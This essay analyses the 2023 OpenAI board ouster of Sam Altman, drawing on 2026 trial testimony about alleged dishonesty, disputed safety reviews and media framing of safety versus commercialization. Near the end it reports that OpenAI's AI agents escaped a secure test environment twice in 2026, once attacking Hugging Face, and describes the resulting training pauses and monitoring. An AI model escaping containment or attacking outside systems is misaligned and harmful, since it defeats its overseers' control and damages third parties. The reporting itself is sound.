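Toner's most personal accusation was that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out after she published "Decoding Intentions". She said the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him by then, so this strengthened a suspicion they already had. The story had rested on anonymous sources in 2023, but McCauley told it under her own name at the trial. She testified that Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley would know her own intentions, but Altman made the alleged remark to someone else.

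Altman was not alone in wanting Toner to leave the board, even if he misreported McCauley's position. In his deposition, Sutskever called her paper "a strange thing for her to do" and said he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed her departure with Altman and had supported it "at least at one point".

Sutskever, a fellow director of Toner's, also confirmed under oath the remark that employees had complained about in their letter. He testified that the executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied with words to the effect that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that moment his own answer was "definitely 'No'". Toner was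 answering an argument the executives were using to get Altman back, and her reply is not evidence that she wanted OpenAI to fail.

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley had also published an article in The Economist about whether AI companies could regulate themselves. They concluded from their time at OpenAI that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Both saw commercial pressure as part of OpenAI's trouble, although neither gave it as the reason for firing Altman.

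### Murati and McCauley

Murati's testimony, which the jury also saw on video on 6 May, supported much of the memo. She was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had created chaos, undermined her as technology chief and at times deceived her. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and after the firing she pressed the directors to justify it more fully. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

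Sutskever remembered discussing Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time". Fortune (2025) names her among the executives who had reportedly questioned whether Altman was suited to the job. She could have doubted him, passed on the evidence and still believed that firing him without an explanation would wreck the company. But this left the directors in a weak position, because their main source of evidence would not defend the firing. In Hagey's account, Murati and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

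The jury saw McCauley's deposition the next day. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she listed "buckets of concerns" about resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. The board had also heard that other people at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty. McCauley doubted that the nonprofit board was really supervising the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

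McCauley also testified that, after the firing, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them about "an evil coup". If those reports were right, the word "coup" in The Daily's episode title was the one Altman's side used for the ouster.

### The disputed safety reviews

The dispute that most clearly involved both honesty and safety was over GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. OpenAI had a committee, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's legal department saw no need for the committee to review a new model, which The New Yorker identified as GPT-4 Turbo. Futurism reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

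Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer at the time, and found that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She called this a "misalignment" between the two men, a word that leaves some room for a misunderstanding, though her "no" was blunt. She then made sure the model went through the safety committee anyway, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*.

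Sutskever had given the incident its own section in the memo, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. He had not spoken to Kwon. Eddy asked him whether the model had gone through the committee, and he did not know. She then asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He had relied on Murati, and he told Eddy that nothing he had learned since had changed his view.

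Molo gave the jury a more damaging version. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was judging Molo's account and did not confirm that it was true. If Murati did send the model to the committee, Altman's alleged falsehood did not prevent the review, and Molo was wrong about the release.

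An earlier incident relates more directly to what Altman told the board. In the winter of 2022, according to Hagey, he told the directors that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later found out that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. These reports match Toner's 2024 statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". The evidence is weaker than for GPT-4 Turbo, however, because Hagey, a journalist, reconstructed the events from insiders' accounts.

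Approval from a safety committee did not guarantee that a model was safe. Lopatto (2026) reported that Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. But outside directors could not test a model themselves, so they depended on being told truthfully whether anyone had reviewed it. A director could object to a false report without thinking the product was dangerous, which may reconcile this testimony with WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety did not cause the ouster.

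### Altman's replies and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Molo opened his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that he said he had not known of some of the specific accusations, criticized how the board handled his removal and attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings". He said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and called the ouster an "incredible betrayal".

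This denial of intent leaves open whether the directors received wrong information. A misunderstanding could well explain a single case, such as the conflict between his account and Kwon's, but it less convincingly explains complaints from four senior people about several years of separate events. Those four were not independent of one another, though. Murati supplied most of Sutskever's evidence, Sutskever took it to Toner and McCauley, and all three directors then had a decision to defend.

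In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California limited what the jury could hear about the ouster. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but OpenAI could not tell jurors that a prominent firm had investigated independently, because that would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". So Musk's lawyers never got to test WilmerHale's findings in front of the jury. The judge also excluded Hagey's Wall Street Journal article about the firing as hearsay, but she allowed questions to Toner about the Economist article because Toner had helped write it.

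On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late under the statute of limitations. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had lied to the directors or why they had fired him.

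## The safety-versus-commercialization framing in hindsight

In "Inside the Coup at OpenAI", Metz described the ouster as part of a split between AI optimists and pessimists. He said the directors who fired Altman wanted to contain the technology, and that employees backed Altman because they were optimists with a stake in the company. He also thought the technology would advance either way, and that neither camp had won yet. Of these claims, his view of the future has held up best and his account of the directors' motives worst.

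### Optimists and pessimists

The split inside OpenAI was real. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that weekend that the launch of ChatGPT had widened existing ideological rifts at the company. Altman had written to staff about "tribes" at OpenAI as early as 2019, as Mathew Ingram noted in the Columbia Journalism Review. Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought the Atlantic's reporting strongly supported the theory that disagreements over speed and commercialization led to the firing. Casey Newton gave an example in Platformer. At its developer conference, 11 days before the ouster, OpenAI announced custom chatbots called GPTs, a first step toward AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, and their release reportedly infuriated Sutskever.

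It is harder to connect this rift to the directors' vote. In a longer account of the ouster published in December 2023, Metz and three colleagues at The New York Times described the directors as "united by a concern" that AI could become more intelligent than people. If Altman shared that concern, it can't alone explain why they fired him. D'Angelo is also hard to place in either camp, since he voted to remove Altman and then stayed on the board that rehired him.

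The December article also reported grievances that had little to do with AI safety. Sutskever believed that Altman was bad-mouthing the board to OpenAI's executives. In October Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight. Two people told the Times that he then warned directors he might quit, though his lawyer called the claim "categorically false".

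The dispute over Altman's chip project fits both explanations. He had been meeting investors in the Middle East about a project to make AI chips, and directors worried that he wasn't sharing all his plans with them. Newton thought the conflict of interest was obvious, because OpenAI was supposed to develop AI cautiously and a new chip company might speed it up considerably. A director pessimistic about AI would have objected to the chips themselves, but any director could have objected to hearing only part of the plan.

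The best evidence for Metz's version is what Murati and Sutskever reportedly said about Altman in 2023. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, repeats two remarks from Hao's reporting. Murati told staff that she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Sutskever said he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button". Both were thinking about very powerful AI, but they objected to Altman, not to building it. The more dangerous they thought AGI would be, the more it mattered whether they could believe the man in charge. So Metz was right that fear of AI was part of the story, but it did not divide the board into two camps.

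### Whether the board wanted to bottle the technology up

Of the directors, Toner best fits this description. Less than two months before the ouster, Newton asked her on stage whether she would use her power to halt OpenAI's work on AGI. She avoided answering, though Newton admits that he worded the question badly. According to the Times's December article, she later told Jason Kwon that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Ingram explained that the logic was to stop anyone at OpenAI from developing a dangerous AI.

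OpenAI's charter supports a less drastic reading. The company promises in it to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A director who took this promise literally could accept the end of OpenAI and still expect somebody to build AGI. The directors' brief merger talks with Anthropic also fit this reading. Anthropic was selling its own chatbot, so a merger would have moved OpenAI's technology to a more cautious owner without taking it off the market.

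The directors' choices that weekend also count against Metz's claim. They first put Murati in charge, who as technology chief had overseen how the company built its products. They then hired Shear, who said he would not have taken the job without their support for commercializing OpenAI's models. The company also kept releasing products. Willison (2023), in *I'm on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, noted that OpenAI shipped a voice feature for ChatGPT in the middle of the crisis.

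Toner and Zilis later complained that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before its launch. Directors need to know about a release to supervise it, whether or not they would have delayed it. Some directors may well have wanted OpenAI to move more slowly, but there is little evidence that they wanted to withhold its technology from the public.

### Why the employees backed Altman

The employees had a financial stake. In a planned tender offer, outside investors would buy employees' existing shares at an $86 billion valuation. If OpenAI collapsed, the sale would not happen and the shares might be worth nothing.

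In December 2023 Business Insider published interviews with current and former employees who thought money explained much of the support for Altman. One current employee said Altman was "not the best CEO" but millions of dollars were at stake. A former employee guessed that about 70 percent of the people who signed were thinking of the tender offer. Others called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff, since hardly anyone wanted to work there and Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay.

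The same interviews contain the first evidence of pressure. One employee said that many "felt pressured" to sign the letter. A group of longtime staff with the most influence and equity had drafted it and begun calling colleagues late on Sunday night. Toner went further on The TED AI Show in 2024. She said that employees had heard they must choose between Altman's immediate return and the destruction of the company, and that some were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner had lost her board seat because of the letter, so she had reason to doubt that the signatures were sincere, but her account of the choice matches what the executives were telling the directors.

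An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon rejected this version. By his account, hundreds of staff learned of the letter in somebody's backyard and were so angry at the board that they rushed to sign. So many people tried at once that the shared document broke, and half the company signed between two and three in the morning. Roon added that signing seemed at the time to mean that employees would give up their OpenAI shares and start again on uncertain terms.

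These accounts can be reconciled. An early signer could have acted out of anger and a late one because nearly everybody else had signed. Money could be a reason both to sign and not to quit, since an employee who wanted to protect the share sale needed the threat to succeed but would lose heavily if he had to carry it out. The letter said only that staff "may" leave, so signing it did not commit them to quitting. Nobody has a reliable count of how many signed for each reason, and Business Insider interviewed only a handful of the more than 700 signers.

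There is much less evidence for Metz's other point, that the employees were optimists. Their letter was about the directors' competence and contained no argument that AI was safe. Because 97 percent of the staff signed, many of the people working on AI safety must have signed too, and Sutskever, who led the superalignment team, certainly did. Later employees have not been uniformly optimistic either. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports that 394 of them signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter on slowing AI development, in 2026. OpenAI had hired many new people by then, so the 2026 letter doesn't show what the 2023 staff believed, but it is a reason not to read their support for Altman as opposition to caution.

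Willison drew a different lesson from the letter. OpenAI had presented itself as an independent group keeping any single corporation from controlling powerful AI, but some 700 of its staff had now threatened to build it at Microsoft.

### Whether either camp won

In November 2023, many commentators thought the optimists had won. Ingram wrote that people who wanted to accelerate AI research "appear to have won the day", and quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who said the drama "came from trying to slow down AI, and instead it will accelerate it". Willison thought the argument over whether OpenAI was a research organization or a fast-growing product company had gone very much Altman's way, while Metz was more cautious.

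For the next two years the commentators looked right. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team within days. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, wrote that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning of the dangers of advanced AI. Time covered the letter in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024).

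Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI on preparing for the risks of AGI, testified about this period at the Musk trial. She said the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, and that she had worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. At the end of 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team as well. It offered the members other jobs, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her continue the work. The Mendocino Voice reports that the superalignment team ended at the same time, but it ended about half a year earlier.

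Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products need enormous computing power but said that the mission did not necessarily need it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Altman told the jury the opposite, saying a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop AI that was both powerful and safe. Much of the dispute over commercialization depends on which of them is right, because if safe AGI costs many billions of dollars, selling products serves the mission.

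Competition also affected OpenAI's written safety rules. In April 2025, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company said it might change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It added that it would not do so lightly and would keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The week before, 12 former employees had argued in a brief filed in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety.

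The restructuring was less one-sided than its critics had feared. OpenAI had first planned to make the company independent of the nonprofit, but Nolan reports that it dropped this plan in May 2025. The version it completed that October left the nonprofit in control. At the trial, David Schizer, a nonprofit expert hired by Musk's side, said the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly evaluating what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. Their exchange did not settle whether the nonprofit would ever stop the company from doing something profitable.

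OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is much harder to describe as a victory for the optimists. That summer its AI agents got out of a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There were also early signs that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's own safety rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

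The new precautions did not prevent another escape in September, which Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards it now works under, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training. OpenAI had also begun to let outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains.

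Altman meanwhile joined a public call to slow down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of the strongest models. Altman agreed within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). He also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That decision is more persuasive than his agreement with Amodei, since it delayed a very large payday. On 30 November, he and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

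This doesn't clearly prove the pessimists right either. OpenAI paused after its own systems had escaped, so the pauses show that it responds to failures but reveal less about how cautious it is before they happen. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's later plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that Congress had passed no new law 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

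OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff also complicates this framing. In 2026 it fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Their account is one side of an employment dispute, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press. But the nonprofit board had tried to remove Altman partly because it could not get reliable information, and if safety staff are afraid to talk, the company has the same problem at a lower level.

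Metz correctly predicted that the technology would advance regardless, and what Altman's opponents did next is some of the strongest evidence. Sutskever and Murati, who supplied most of the case against him, both left OpenAI and founded AI companies. Amodei, who had left earlier over similar doubts, now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. Metz was also right that neither camp had won, though the two are now hard to tell apart. Amodei warns of disaster while building some of the most powerful models in the world, and Altman now does much the same.

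### Criticism of the coverage

Some people doubted the safety explanation at the time. Willison said he was completely confused for the first three days, then concluded that the cause was years of dysfunction on the board. Mowshowitz treated the affair as a fight for control of the board. Newton complained that social media had reduced the debate to "warring fandoms" and that the directors' silence had made Altman its hero.

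Ingram repeated the framing in the Columbia Journalism Review, which might have been expected to question it, since its subject is journalism. He contrasted Toner's "take-it-slow" approach with the "move-fast-and-break-things" attitude associated with Altman. He also misquoted the board as saying Altman had been "less than candid", and described the employees' share sale as an initial public offering. These errors are small, but omitting the word "consistently" from the quotation removes the suggestion of a pattern, which was almost the only information the directors had given.

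Reporters could reasonably defend framing the firing as a dispute over safety. The directors would not explain their decision, and people who did talk often had something to gain. Reuters reported that a research project called Q*, which had apparently done some basic mathematics, might have contributed to the firing, but other sources soon cast doubt on this. The disagreement about safety was long-standing and well documented, so it was a sensible choice for Metz to describe it.

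The framing was also closer to the truth than its critics allowed, because some of the alleged lack of candor was about safety. Several of the disputed statements concerned whether a committee had reviewed a model before release. *OpenAI #16*, a later commentary by Mowshowitz, cites a confirmation of the unapproved GPT-4 test in India. A reporter who left safety out of the story would have missed why those statements mattered. Metz erred in emphasis and partly corrected this within weeks, in a December article he co-wrote. It covered what Altman had allegedly told directors about McCauley's view of Toner, which McCauley called "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Altman remembered the conversations very differently.

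### The Daily's account in May 2026

The Daily returned to the subject on 18 May 2026 in *The Courtroom Showdown Between Elon Musk and Sam Altman*. Natalie Kitroeff, the host, talked to Mike Isaac, a technology reporter who had attended the trial for three weeks and had worked with Metz on the December 2023 article. They discuss the ouster in only a few sentences. Isaac brings it up when Kitroeff asks how Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's image, and he treats it as the start of a series of public accusations that Altman tells different people different things. He does not mention optimists or pessimists on the board.

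Isaac made one mistake about the firing. He said Altman was fired for not being "consistently candid with the executives at the company", but the board's complaint was about what Altman told the board. The difference matters because directors can't supervise a chief executive who misleads them. The slip is understandable after three weeks in that courtroom, where Murati, an executive, had testified that Altman deceived her, which made it easy to confuse her complaint with the board's.

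In the episode, Isaac places the old division in 2015, when Musk, who feared that AI would harm humanity, argued with Larry Page of Google, who thought things would be fine even if AI outlived people. Page called Musk a "speciesist", and Musk went on to help found OpenAI. Isaac, who called himself cynical about grand talk in Silicon Valley, thought the founders' fears were sincere because they had expressed them in private emails when few other people cared about AI.

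By 2026, in his telling, the fight was over which billionaire the jury believed. Kitroeff and Isaac ran into the same difficulty as Barbaro and Metz in 2023, because they recorded their conversation while the jury was still deliberating and Kitroeff had to add the verdict at the end.
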